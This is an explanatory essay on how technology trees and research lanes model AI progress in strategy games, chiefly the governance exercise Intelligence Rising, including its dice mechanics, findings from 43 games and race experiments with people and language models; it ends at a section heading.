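# Technology trees and research tracks as models of AI progress in strategy games

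## What a technology tree is and why AI games use one

A technology tree is a set of possible advances that a game designer chooses before play, with links showing which advances a player must obtain before others. Commercial strategy games have long used technology trees to represent the history of technology, from bronze working to nuclear fission. Since 2019, AI governance researchers have also used them in role-played scenarios about the future of AI, to determine what the players' laboratories can invent and when. In one of these games, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build very advanced AI.

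Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, played in person or by video call. Players take the parts of governments, companies or other bodies and decide what those bodies do as a scenario unfolds. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) place the format between two other kinds of wargame. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, say what they would do and discuss their reasons, usually without affecting the scenario. A full-scale wargame lasts days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year or longer to plan. In a tabletop exercise, the players' decisions change what happens next, but one person can usually run it. This facilitator describes the opening situation, collects each team's actions, decides what those actions lead to and reports the new state of the world.

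Many exercises follow a script. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes the traditional form as a sequence of prepared events, or injects, that the facilitator delivers at set times. A script works well enough when the technology in the scenario already exists and only the players' response is open. In a game about future AI, the players are also meant to influence what the laboratories invent. Suppose a team playing a company puts most of its staff on software that can do AI research by itself. Somebody has to decide whether the project succeeds this year, in five years or never. Much of the later game depends on that decision, including which country has the better cyberweapons and whether a rival government feels threatened. If a script had already set the answer, the team's choice would make no difference.

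In the first versions of the game, the facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes two years of this freeform play, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. One game had three players, as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and press reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence. The facilitator had determined all the technological progress up to that point. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning that person's own picture of how AI develops. They tried to keep it accurate by following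 the research literature and by asking players, after each game, to record where they disagreed with a ruling. When they moved to a more structured game, they wrote down part of this world model in advance as a technology tree.

### Nodes, links and tracks

Each advance in a technology tree is a node. If a player must complete one node before researching another, the earlier node is a prerequisite of the later one. A small invented example, much simpler than any real game, has six nodes:

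- a language model and a game-playing agent, which have no prerequisites, so that any team can start on them in the first turn;
- tool use, the ability of a model to operate other programs, which needs the language model;
- a world simulator, which predicts how a physical environment responds to actions and needs the game-playing agent;
- a software agent, which completes long programming jobs alone and needs both tool use and the game-playing agent;
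- an automated researcher, which needs either the software agent or the world simulator.

A team must complete all of the software agent's prerequisites (an AND link) but only one of the automated researcher's (an OR link). A route is a sequence of nodes that ends in a given ability, and here two routes end in the automated researcher. Going through the software agent requires completing five nodes, counting the automated researcher itself, while going through the world simulator requires three.

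Commercial games contain both kinds of link. *Technology Trees*, Ghys's comparison of four historical strategy games, gives examples from Civilization IV (2005), where the compass requires both iron working and sailing, while animal husbandry requires either hunting or agriculture. Other games in the comparison lack these cross-connections. In Empire Earth (2001), for example, each technology leads only to the next one in its separate branch. Such a branch is a research track, or lane, a single line of nodes or levels that players climb in order. A designer can also put each research advance on a breakthrough card, which enters play by a draw, a purchase or the facilitator's choice. The six nodes above could become six cards that keep their links, or the designer could drop the links and let the shuffle determine the order.

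A technology tree is seldom a tree in the mathematical sense. In a rooted tree, every node after the root has exactly one parent, but the software agent has two prerequisites. Heinimäki and Elomaa's *Quality Measures for Improving Technology Trees* (2015) therefore treats these structures as directed graphs, in which each technology is a point and an arrow runs from each prerequisite to whatever it makes available. The graphs are typically acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If the software agent and the automated researcher each required the other, no team could begin on either, though a loop might do no harm if an OR link let a team enter it from another side. A graph without loops can also be printed with every arrow pointing to the right, which is how Avin and colleagues drew theirs.

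Two plain arrows into a node look the same whether the node requires both prerequisites (AND) or either one (OR), so the designer has to mark the difference in some other way. Heinimäki and Elomaa attach costs to sets of arrows instead of single arrows, so each combination of prerequisites that opens a node can have its own cost.

### From a board game to a computer game

Francis Tresham, a British designer, published the board game Civilization in 1980 through his own company, Hartland Trefoil. In an interview for Tabletop Gaming's *‘In 200 years people will be playing this game’* (2019), he traced the idea to a historical atlas he found in the library of a Royal Air Force technical school, where he worked as a radio instructor. He recalled inventing the technology tree as "largely spontaneous".

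The technology tree that Tresham invented for *Civilization* (1980) was looser than the later form. Players lead ancient peoples around the Mediterranean and use sets of trade goods to buy advances, which are printed on cards. There are sixteen kinds of card in four groups (arts, sciences, crafts and civics), with values from 30 to 240 points. Most links between them are discounts. Each craft a player holds takes 10 points off the price of any other craft, and each science takes 20 points off any other science. The only strict prerequisite is Law, which a player needs before buying Democracy or Philosophy. A rich enough player could therefore buy most of the cards in any order, although Tabletop Gaming describes a tree in which every discovery unlocks more sophisticated ones.

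Sid Meier's Civilization (1991) brought the technology tree to video games, and later games in the series use a strict version. In Civilization II, as Trevor Owens explains in *Science Grows On Trees* on Play the Past, a player must discover the alphabet before writing, and both writing and a code of laws before literacy. How much Tresham's board game influenced Meier is disputed. Soren Johnson, lead designer of Civilization IV, writes on his site Designer Notes that the board game's card discounts are probably the closest parallel to Meier's tree, but that Meier has always said the game was not a big influence. However, one of Meier's co-developers had worked on the American version of an earlier Tresham game about railways. AI games adopted the strict form. In the tree that Avin and colleagues designed, a team that skips an early technology cannot research the later ones that depend on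 it, rather than just paying more for them.

### What designers and facilitators gain

Ghys played the four games for about 160 hours and interviewed their lead designers by e-mail. This work suggests that games use technology trees partly to give players choices. Where the links interlock, as in Civilization IV, players have to plan far ahead to reach a particular advance. Separate tracks give a different choice, and Rick Goodman, who led the design of Age of Empires (1997) and Empire Earth, told Ghys that he wanted players to be able to go far down one path and ignore the others. The tree also introduces new units, buildings and abilities a few at a time, and each addition rewards the player for continuing.

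A technology tree also gives a session a story. Players start with a few basic advances, have many options in the middle and end with the powers they have accumulated, and they always have a next node to aim for. Johnson told Ghys that without such chains of advances players would be "flailing about randomly". He also accepted that the chains give his game a deterministic model of history, in which technology follows a set course.

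These are designers' reasons, and Ghys did not study how players respond. Avin and colleagues watched people play their AI game and found that the number of research options could overwhelm them as more capabilities became available. Some players picked at random, some took the first target that looked good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's mechanics, though they suspect that real decision-makers would face the same difficulty if AI progress sped up research. Rewards for persistence probably matter less in an exercise than in a commercial game, since the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed took almost 200 hours in total, an average of under five hours each.

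A technology tree leaves a facilitator with less to invent on the spot, a benefit that the designer of a computer game does not need. When a team announces a project, the facilitator can check the tree to see whether the team can attempt it yet, and save their judgement for diplomacy, espionage and law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even the structured game required decisions during play, such as how a government nationalises a company or how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

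Some of the work that a technology tree saves during a session has to be done in the weeks before it. The cybersecurity exercises in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* use milestones, which trigger the next event when a team takes a particular action. Sometimes trainees miss an action that the designer thought obvious, so the milestone never activates and the exercise stalls. Changing one part of the scenario also means changing the milestones and the feedback to trainees. Designing a technology tree takes similar work, because one misplaced prerequisite can block every later technology that depends on it.

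A technology tree also makes sessions easier to compare, which helps facilitators and anyone else who wants to learn from the games. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across their freeform games, which differed in roles, dates and technologies. The more constrained version gave them a better chance of finding patterns, although they had played it only a few times when they wrote. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could list recurring storylines from four years of play, excluding games that used a new mechanic for government policy. The comparison is still rough because the evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, resolved some situations differently, and regularly swapped lessons with one another.

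### Three design decisions

The designer of a technology tree has to decide which advances to include, how to link them, and what a team must do to obtain one. The designer can change any of these without changing the others.

The choice of technologies for a tree is not obvious, even for the past. Johnson wrote down what he thought were the 80 most important human innovations, tacked the slips to a cork board and joined them with rubber bands. Goodman began with hundreds of inventions from history books and kept those that were both important and useful in play, which ruled out many of the most significant. Ghys found that the four games shared on average only about a third of their technologies with one another, and that monotheism was the only one in all four. None of the games had anything on textiles. The games also gave the same technology different effects. The printing press brings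 in knowledge in one game and gold in another, and in a third it lets priests convert other priests. These designers could choose from the historical record, but the designer of an AI game has to list things that nobody has yet built, so the later nodes are forecasts.

Links raise a different problem, which Heinimäki and Elomaa illustrate with a deliberately faulty tree. All its links are OR links, and each has a price in gold nuggets. The integrated circuit, satellite navigation and the cruise missile are meant to be equally advanced. Reaching the integrated circuit costs at least 62 nuggets and satellite navigation at least 60, but a player can reach the cruise missile for seven because a cheap link runs to it from the javelin. Any sensible player will always take that route. In the six-node example, the world simulator offers a similar short cut to the automated researcher. The javelin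 link is plainly a mistake, since we know roughly how cruise missiles were developed. Whether simulators really are a short cut to automated research is an open question that playing the game cannot answer.

The last decision is how a team obtains a node once it is open. In Civilization II, as Owens describes it on Play the Past, taxes and scientists produce research points every turn, and the advance arrives when the total is high enough. In Tresham's board game, players buy advances with trade goods, and each card has a limited number of copies. Jones (1990), in *Civilizing Influences*, a strategy guide to the game, counts the resulting competition for the more expensive cards among the main influences on long-term planning. The method matters even when the nodes and links stay the same. If the automated researcher requires a fixed number of points, a team can work out the turn in which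 it will arrive, and so can any rival who knows the team's budget. In Avin and colleagues' game, by contrast, each team divides a limited stock of AI "talent" among its projects every turn, a step known as R&D allocation, and rolls one die for each unit committed, so nobody knows when an advance will come.

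## How research works in Intelligence Rising

In 2018, a year before Intelligence Rising had a technology tree, one of its designers, Shahar Avin, managed a project to add AI to the tree of the commercial game Civilization V. The developer Shai Shapira built the modification, or mod. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Avin worked, released it to let players experience the difficult decisions that might come with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

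The mod's new technologies come late in the tree, so GameWatcher, in *Cambridge researchers create Skynet within Civilization V* (2018), advised players to start in the Modern Era. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* lists Machine Learning and Orthogonality Thesis among the new technologies. Orthogonality Thesis is named after the philosophical claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one that harms people. In the ordinary game, a player can win through science by sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces this victory with a race to collect a certain number of AI research points, which players produce by building AI research centres.

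Every research centre also adds to a risk counter that all players share. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and all players lose. Safety centres slow the counter, but players can research AI long before they can research ways to make it safe. They can also develop military AI, which gives them an advantage in war but adds significantly to the counter.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* found the mod's AI danger easy to avoid. The reviewer's civilisation was so far ahead of its neighbours that it had no use for military AI and could wait for safety centres before building many research centres. A harder difficulty setting might have made the risks more tempting. The reviewer's main objection was that players know the exact number at which AI takes over, when much of the real danger comes from nobody knowing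 where that point is. Players of the mod can therefore plan how much risk to take, whereas in Intelligence Rising dice influence both when an advance arrives and whether the final system is safe.

### From freeform play to an online game

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play that Avin played in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to CSER's page about the game, the role-play "did not end well". Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher spent the next two years developing the idea as freeform play.

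The technology tree came out of a five-day workshop at the institute in September 2019. The designers fixed the roles, the teams' resources and the research options, and wrote rules for resolving actions. According to CSER, these changes let a wider range of people take part fully.

The structured game has four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, eight players played the presidents and defence chiefs of China and the United States, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. Some later games used Microsoft or Baidu as the companies.

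The designers held a second workshop in February 2020 and moved the game online when the pandemic stopped in-person play. They began testing the online version that April, using Google Slides for the game materials and Discord for conversation. This version had formal conditions for winning and losing and a simpler technology tree. It also added "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI applications that the designers had listed in advance. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players opening the same digital materials on laptops and phones.

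### What happens in a turn

The designers introduce players to the game with a short, undated set of slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. It describes a game of four to six turns, each lasting about half an hour and representing two years. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as a stock of AI talent.

A turn starts with negotiation, when teams can make deals, share plans or mislead one another. For example, a company might ask a government to pay for safety research, or two governments might discuss a treaty. In the first turn, teams have ten minutes to get into character, respond to the state of the world and choose their first actions.

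Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public, and players describe them in their own words. The limit forces players to prioritize. For example, if a US government team uses one action on the next election (held every two turns) and the other on a cyberattack, it has none left for regulating AI.

Allocating R&D does not use up any of these policy actions, so a team never has to choose between research and diplomacy. Every turn, each team must assign all its talent to basic research (which can open later stages of the tree), to developing products and other applications, or to safety research. A team that wants to slow the development of dangerous AI therefore cannot leave its researchers idle and has to give them other work.

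Teams can keep their R&D allocation secret, and they commit to their plans before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the plans together, dealing privately with the secret ones.

Policy actions can also change how much research a team can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples in which a US government team issues more visas to AI researchers, Tencent funds university scholarships, and China slows American teams' research by blockading Taiwan's exports of computer chips. "Talent" originally referred to researchers, but in later games it also covered data and computing power. The designers eventually added a separate mechanism for computing power when a participant asked for one.

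### The dice

In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator uses six-sided dice and a 5 or 6 counts as a success, so each die a team rolls for its talent has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Avin and colleagues do not give the score needed.

The designers have not published the full rules, and these descriptions leave out how many successes a project needs. If one success is enough, a project with *n* units of talent succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. The table compares this with a rule that requires two successes in the same turn.

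| Units of talent on the project | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if it needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

A team with six units of talent would do better to split them between two projects if each project needs one success, but to put them all into one project if it needs two. If one success is enough, an equal split produces 1.4 advances per turn on average, compared with 0.9 from a single project. If a project needs two successes, the split produces only 0.5 advances, compared with 0.65. Even with the easier rule and all six units on one project, a team fails about once in eleven attempts.

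### What a success brings

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* shows three cards from the first level of language technology:

- General Language Model is a "paper", the game's label for basic research, and gives the team one extra unit of talent.
- Prompt Continuation is a product, an application that the company can sell, and adds one to its budget.
- Automated Propaganda is a capability, an application that a team can use to gain power, and adds one to its soft power.

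The extra talent from General Language Model gives the team another die in every later turn. If one success is enough, a team with three units of talent on a project would raise its chance of succeeding from 70% to 80% by adding a fourth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues connect this emphasis on talent to the AI laboratory DeepMind. In 2019, its breakthroughs seemed to attract more of the best researchers, who then made further breakthroughs. They add that the later rise of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic weakened the idea that one laboratory would dominate the field.

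Products bring in money sooner, and a company can spend its budget on hiring researchers. Players therefore choose between risky basic research and profitable products, which is one of the choices that interested the designers. Capabilities matter more to the contest between states. Besides Automated Propaganda, the tree includes automated vulnerability discovery (finding security flaws in software), an autonomous cyber weapon and autonomous weapon systems.

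A team can also benefit from research it has not done. If another team publishes a breakthrough, several companies may start working on whatever it makes possible. The facilitator can announce that somebody outside the game has made the discovery independently. Teams can also steal research through a cyberattack or by bribing a rival's staff. Theft is especially common late in the game, when one side may have better AI and the other better cyber power.

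Some products and capabilities create concerns, which players can try to reduce through policy actions. If they do not, global stability tends to fall. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and often reaches 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of these concerns and partly because of hostile actions between China and the United States. If it falls to zero, everyone loses. The first structured game had a similar measure, "world chaos", which covered both the harmful effects of AI and the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems such as inequality and climate change.

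### From a branching tree to two lanes

The 2019 technology tree is a chart of boxes running from left to right. Each box represents a technology with its own products and capabilities. Product cards list the technology each product requires and its effect on the game's scores.

The online version replaced this chart with two lanes. One covers language and world-modelling, an AI system's ability to represent how the world works and predict what will happen. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by rewarding it for good results, and advances to increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels. General Language Model, for example, belongs to Language 1.

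Lanes are easier to follow than the many open boxes that had overwhelmed some players, because each lane has a clear next level. Players still have to choose between basic research and applications within a level. But lanes give players fewer ways to approach advanced AI than a large branching tree can. The designers had to place each future advance in one of two lines of research or leave it out.

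The designers made progress through the tree faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to experience rapid change and consider that it might really happen. They also chose a shorter timeline to keep the countries and their rivalries familiar, since a game that ended in 2050 or 2100 would need a believable account of world politics in those years. Avin and colleagues told players about this choice in the discussion after every game and acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance so fast.

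### The top of the tree

The tree has four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to two possible forms of radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's name for its most advanced technology. RTAI would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. CSER adds that the change would be practically irreversible and would affect most important parts of life.

The first form is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the game defines as a system that acts on its own to pursue goals. The second is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. CAIS is a large collection of AI systems that each provide a limited service. Together they can do almost any task, but no single system pursues goals across all of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether a team has to reach the top of both lanes before it can build either form.

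A team wins if it develops AGI or CAIS safely. It can also win without either, by raising its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget three points above the next highest team's and keeping it there for a full turn. If any team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures, everybody loses.

The tree includes safety technologies that teams can research before deploying RTAI, but these do not guarantee that it will be safe. When a team deploys RTAI, it usually has to roll dice to find out whether the system is safe. If several teams develop RTAI in the final turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. For example, if two teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both would be safe would be 64%.

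An international agreement to slow development does not remove this last risk. Even if every team obeys it, the facilitator typically still asks for a roll, because the designers think safe RTAI would depend on solving difficult technical problems as well as good government.

### Changes since 2023

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research about governing the most capable AI models. Government players had often struggled to invent effective regulation, so a prepared set of policies could help them, just as the technology tree helps players choose research. It could also steer them towards the policies the designers had thought of.

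By March 2025, teams could play as newer companies. The Axios article *Seeing the future of AI* describes a game with cards and dice in which the company teams might be OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Google as an option for larger groups. A full game took four to five hours and a short version about three. The designers do not appear to have published any account of changes to the technology tree in 2025 or 2026.

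The tree never fully replaced freeform play. Two of the five versions of Intelligence Rising that CSER lists are freeform, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The others are an online game, a tabletop game and an educational board game. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity the team set up in 2022, now manages the game.

### The evidence from 43 games

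Most published evidence about how people play Intelligence Rising comes from the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. They were played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often have a strong interest in AI risk. These had 20 to 60 participants. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as university classes, think tanks and AI companies, and usually had 8 to 12. Most of these groups came through word of mouth. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

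This probably made the players' actions more realistic, but it also means that the games provide little evidence of how other people would behave. Senior officials with no background in AI might give research less attention, or trust the companies more. The participants were also mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. Some of them had to play Chinese leaders, and the facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable in these roles.

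Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated a game, collected the facilitators' views. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own notes and asked them to answer three questions separately: what the lessons were for policymakers, which storylines recurred, and how their own opinions had changed. The facilitators then grouped their answers together. Answering separately first somewhat reduced the risk that they would just agree with one another, although they had been sharing lessons from their games for years.

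Facilitators had completed a form after only 17 of the 43 games (about 40%) and had written reports for clients after about a quarter, so the study had to rely on memory for many of the others. The paper's breakdown of the 38 games for existing groups is also off by one, since it lists 22 as paid and 17 as unpaid. The designers have also surveyed players before and after sessions, and planned to publish those results separately.

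A larger problem for learning about the technology tree is that the study has no games with a different tree for comparison, because the designers made no significant changes to the core rules of the online version during these four years.

This makes it hard to tell whether some results come from the players or from the design. For example, the facilitators report that companies usually develop AI faster than governments can respond. But they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create concerns for governments unless governments acted early. Real governments may well face the same problem, but these games cannot show how often government players would have fallen behind under different rules.

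## Prerequisite chains and what they do to a race

Some effects of a technology tree follow from arithmetic, regardless of who plays. Suppose a laboratory needs three advances in a fixed order and has a one-in-two chance each turn of achieving the next one. Each advance takes two turns on average, so the whole chain takes an average of six.

The chance of finishing within five turns is exactly one half. If each turn is a coin toss and heads is a success, either heads or tails must come up at least three times in five tosses, and each is equally likely to do so. The average is longer than five turns because a few laboratories take a very long time. About one in seven has still not finished after eight turns.

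Suppose an ability needs two of these chains (an AND link) and the laboratory works on both in parallel. Each chain has a one-in-two chance of being complete by turn five, so the chance that both are complete by then is one in four.

| Turns played | One chain complete | Both chains complete |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 2% |
| 4 | 31% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 66% | 43% |
| 7 | 77% | 60% |
| 8 | 86% | 73% |

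The ability takes 7.3 turns on average, only about a turn longer than a single chain, but the chance of having it early is much lower. These figures assume the laboratory can work on both chains at full strength. If dividing its staff cut the chance of completing a step each turn to one in four, the chance of having the ability within five turns would be about 1%.

### What a chain assumes about research

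Every node listed in an ordinary technology tree can be achieved, so a team that fails to reach one has only been unlucky. Ghys points out that historical games leave out famous dead ends such as the zeppelin, because every path in a technology tree should lead somewhere. If each of the three steps instead had a one-in-five chance of being impossible, about half of all such chains could never be completed. After three failures at one step, the chance that the step was impossible would have risen from 20% to 67%, and a laboratory would have good reason to move its staff elsewhere. In an ordinary technology tree, the odds of success next turn are the same after any number of failures, so past failures never give a laboratory this reason to stop.

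Completed nodes also stay completed, whereas real laboratories can lose abilities when the people who understood a system leave or a project closes. If each failed turn also carried a 50% chance of losing the latest advance, the three-step chain would take eight and a half turns on average instead of six, and the chance of finishing within five turns would fall from 50% to 37%.

A team also cannot skip a step. If it could try the last step immediately, with only a one-in-four chance of success each turn, it would finish in four turns on average. The ban on skipping can therefore delay an ability more than a large drop in the odds of success would, unless the designer has added a second route.

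Every team can see the goal and plan backwards from it. A team with two steps left and four turns to play has a 69% chance of finishing, while a team with three steps left has 31%. Teams can use these odds to decide whether to continue or spend their effort on something else. Rivals can calculate each other's odds too, although secret R&D allocation in Intelligence Rising can hide how far a team has got.

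Avin and colleagues found that players were more likely to reach agreements when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. A printed technology tree may therefore make cooperation easier, because players can count the remaining steps. The heads of real laboratories have no such chart and may disagree about whether a dangerous system is one advance away or ten.

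### How players chose what to research

Avin and colleagues noticed that players with many research options either chose at random, settled for a good-enough target or aimed for one distant technology. The published rules may explain each of these habits.

Choosing at random does little harm if the options look alike. The three sample cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* each add one point to a score, and a new player may have no idea which point will matter later. Settling for a good-enough target makes sense when a turn lasts half an hour and the team also has to negotiate and choose two policy actions. Aiming for a distant technology is reasonable because a team can win by building AGI or CAIS safely, and the tree shows how to get there.

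Players may also bring these habits with them. Someone who already believes that AGI will decide the century will probably head for the top of any tree. To separate the two explanations, a designer could give some groups five open nodes and others twenty, with the same roles, rewards and time. If players still chose at random with five nodes, the number of options would not be the main cause. The designer could also hide the top level of the tree in some games, and players who still aimed for AGI would have brought that goal with them.

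The designers made a similar change when they replaced the branching tree with two lanes, but Avin and colleagues did not report how often players chose in each way, so there is no figure to compare with the later games.

Players' choices also depend on experience. According to an Age of Empires strategy guide that Ghys quotes, competitive players discovered that hunting and picking berries produced food much faster than farming, so they stopped building early farms and reached the Bronze Age about a minute sooner. The faster method had always been available, but players needed practice to find it. A group that plays Intelligence Rising once, in a few hours, may make choices that it would abandon by its fifth game.

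Avin and colleagues also reported that, in almost all games, players kept putting all the R&D resources they could into more advanced technologies, even when the value of an advance was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. In versions that required teams to assign all their talent every turn, that rule could explain part of this behavior. A designer could test this by letting teams leave talent unused or move it to work outside AI.

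The technology tree is probably not the only cause. According to CSER, the early freeform scenarios, which had no tree, typically continued until RTAI emerged. That is weak evidence about what players wanted, because a game that runs until RTAI appears will always end with it.

### Why safety research came last

Across the 43 games, the facilitators usually saw a race develop between the technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often left safety research until the end.

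In Intelligence Rising, safety technologies are separate nodes, and a company needs them only when it deploys RTAI. Suppose a company needs three advances and one safety technology, researches them one at a time, and has a one-in-two chance per turn of completing the one it is working on. The four take eight turns on average in any order, so the company should choose the order based on what it gains along the way.

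Basic research can bring a team extra talent, as General Language Model does. None of the three sample cards is a safety technology, and the designers have not published what safety nodes give a team before deployment. If they give nothing, the order of research affects how quickly a team finishes. For example, a company might start with three units of talent, need one successful die per step, and gain one unit from each of its three advances. It would finish in 4.9 turns on average if it left safety until last, and in 5.2 turns if it did safety first. At two years per turn, the difference is about eight months. That could decide a close race, so even a player who cared a great deal about safety might leave it until last.

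The players could have produced the same pattern even if the rules hadn't encouraged it. Many of them knew the field and had probably heard the argument that competition makes companies neglect safety, so they may have acted it out when asked to play a company.

A designer could test the influence of the rules by making safety part of every advance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a rule of this kind, although its game had no technology tree. People recruited online played companies in pairs, and the analysis covered the choices of 338 of them. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or the two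 split it if they tied.

A winning or tied player could then lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Switching to Safe late in the race lowered this chance but could not eliminate it. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe for six rounds and then Safe for three would still have a 60% chance of losing everything.

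People chose Unsafe often, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The study was designed to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference between them. In later, exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice.

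The payoffs encourage much of this behaviour, which limits what these results show about how people behave in a race. If each player sticks to one choice throughout a nine-round race, the average length, and the maximum risk is 60%, the best reply is to match the rival. Against a Safe rival, Safe earns 59 points and Unsafe about 49. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns about 27 points and Safe 5. The same replies are best at 90%, so the rules roughly reward copying a rival.

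Players who fall behind also have a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winning or tied player can lose everything, so a player who finishes behind keeps all the points earned during the race. Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and carries no risk unless the player catches up.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition the same, so their experiment cannot show how people would behave if falling behind had milder consequences. To learn whether separate safety nodes cause the delay in Intelligence Rising, a designer would need to run the same tree with two safety rules. One group would research safety as separate nodes. The other would choose between a fast and a careful version of each advance, with the risk adding up. If companies in the second group still took the fast version until the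 last turn, the separate nodes would not explain the delay.

The effect of a predictable ending needs a separate test. Players of Intelligence Rising expect four to six turns. Near the end, a company has less reason to worry that a government will punish it for neglecting safety, because few turns remain. The online race avoided this problem by giving each round from the fifth on a one-in-five chance of being the last. Facilitators could use a similar rule in some games and announce a fixed last turn in others. If companies did safety research earlier when they could not predict the end, the fixed last turn would partly explain why they delay it in the other games.

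### Why several teams arrived together

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that several teams often reached RTAI on the same final turn, sometimes after a basic advance had been made public. This left several powerful actors instead of one, which matters for policy because the two outcomes need different agreements.

Some joint arrivals would happen by chance. If two teams work separately on the three-step chain, and each has a one-in-two chance per turn of completing its current step, they finish on the same turn about 14% of the time. If whichever team completes one of the first two steps publishes it, so that both can start the next step together, the chance of finishing on the same turn rises to one in three. The average time to the first finish also falls from 4.7 turns to 4.0.

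Better odds at the last step make it even more common for teams to finish on the same turn. In Intelligence Rising, if one successful die is enough, three units of talent give a 70% chance of success per turn. Two teams that started the last step together with those odds would finish on the same turn 54% of the time. Turns also last two years, so one team could be almost two years ahead of another and still finish on the same turn.

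The game's ending also limits what the facilitators could see. A team wins by developing RTAI safely, so play will usually stop on the turn when RTAI first appears. Facilitators would then see a second team develop RTAI only if it did so on the same turn, and would miss a rival that was one turn behind.

The length of the tree makes RTAI likely to appear near the end of a session. If a team needs one success at each of the four levels and has a 70% chance of success each turn, it reaches the top in 5.7 turns on average, with a 25% chance of doing so within four turns and a 75% chance within six. In a game of four to six turns, RTAI would often appear close to the last turn even if nobody was trying to finish on time.

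Players still influence the result. A team decides whether to publish an advance, and a team that sees a rival approaching the top may put all its talent into catching up. Facilitators could first run games in which nobody can publish or steal research. If joint arrivals remained common, publishing and stealing would not be the main cause. They could also use shorter turns with lower odds, and continue play for two turns after the first RTAI to see how far behind the next team is. The calculated figures provide a baseline for all these games. If two teams that started the last step together with even odds tied in about a third of games, chance alone could explain the ties.

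### The cost of finding out

Comparisons of this kind would need many games. If joint arrivals occurred in half of games under the current rules and in a quarter under a new rule, an experimenter would need about 58 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The facilitators ran 43 games in just under four years, so at that rate the comparison would take about ten years.

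Language models can play far more games than people can. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, and added versions with three to five companies. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react differently to the level of risk, to a rival's last move and to being ahead or behind. All the models played by the same rules, so these differences came from the models themselves. The effect of adding companies also varied from model to model.

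Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Changing the required answer format or supplying correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, even under the same rules. If models played differently after a designer changed a technology tree, the new wording might be the cause. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human players, and they limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested. A designer could still use models to look for rules worth testing, then test those in the limited sessions available with people.

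## Does technology have a fixed order?

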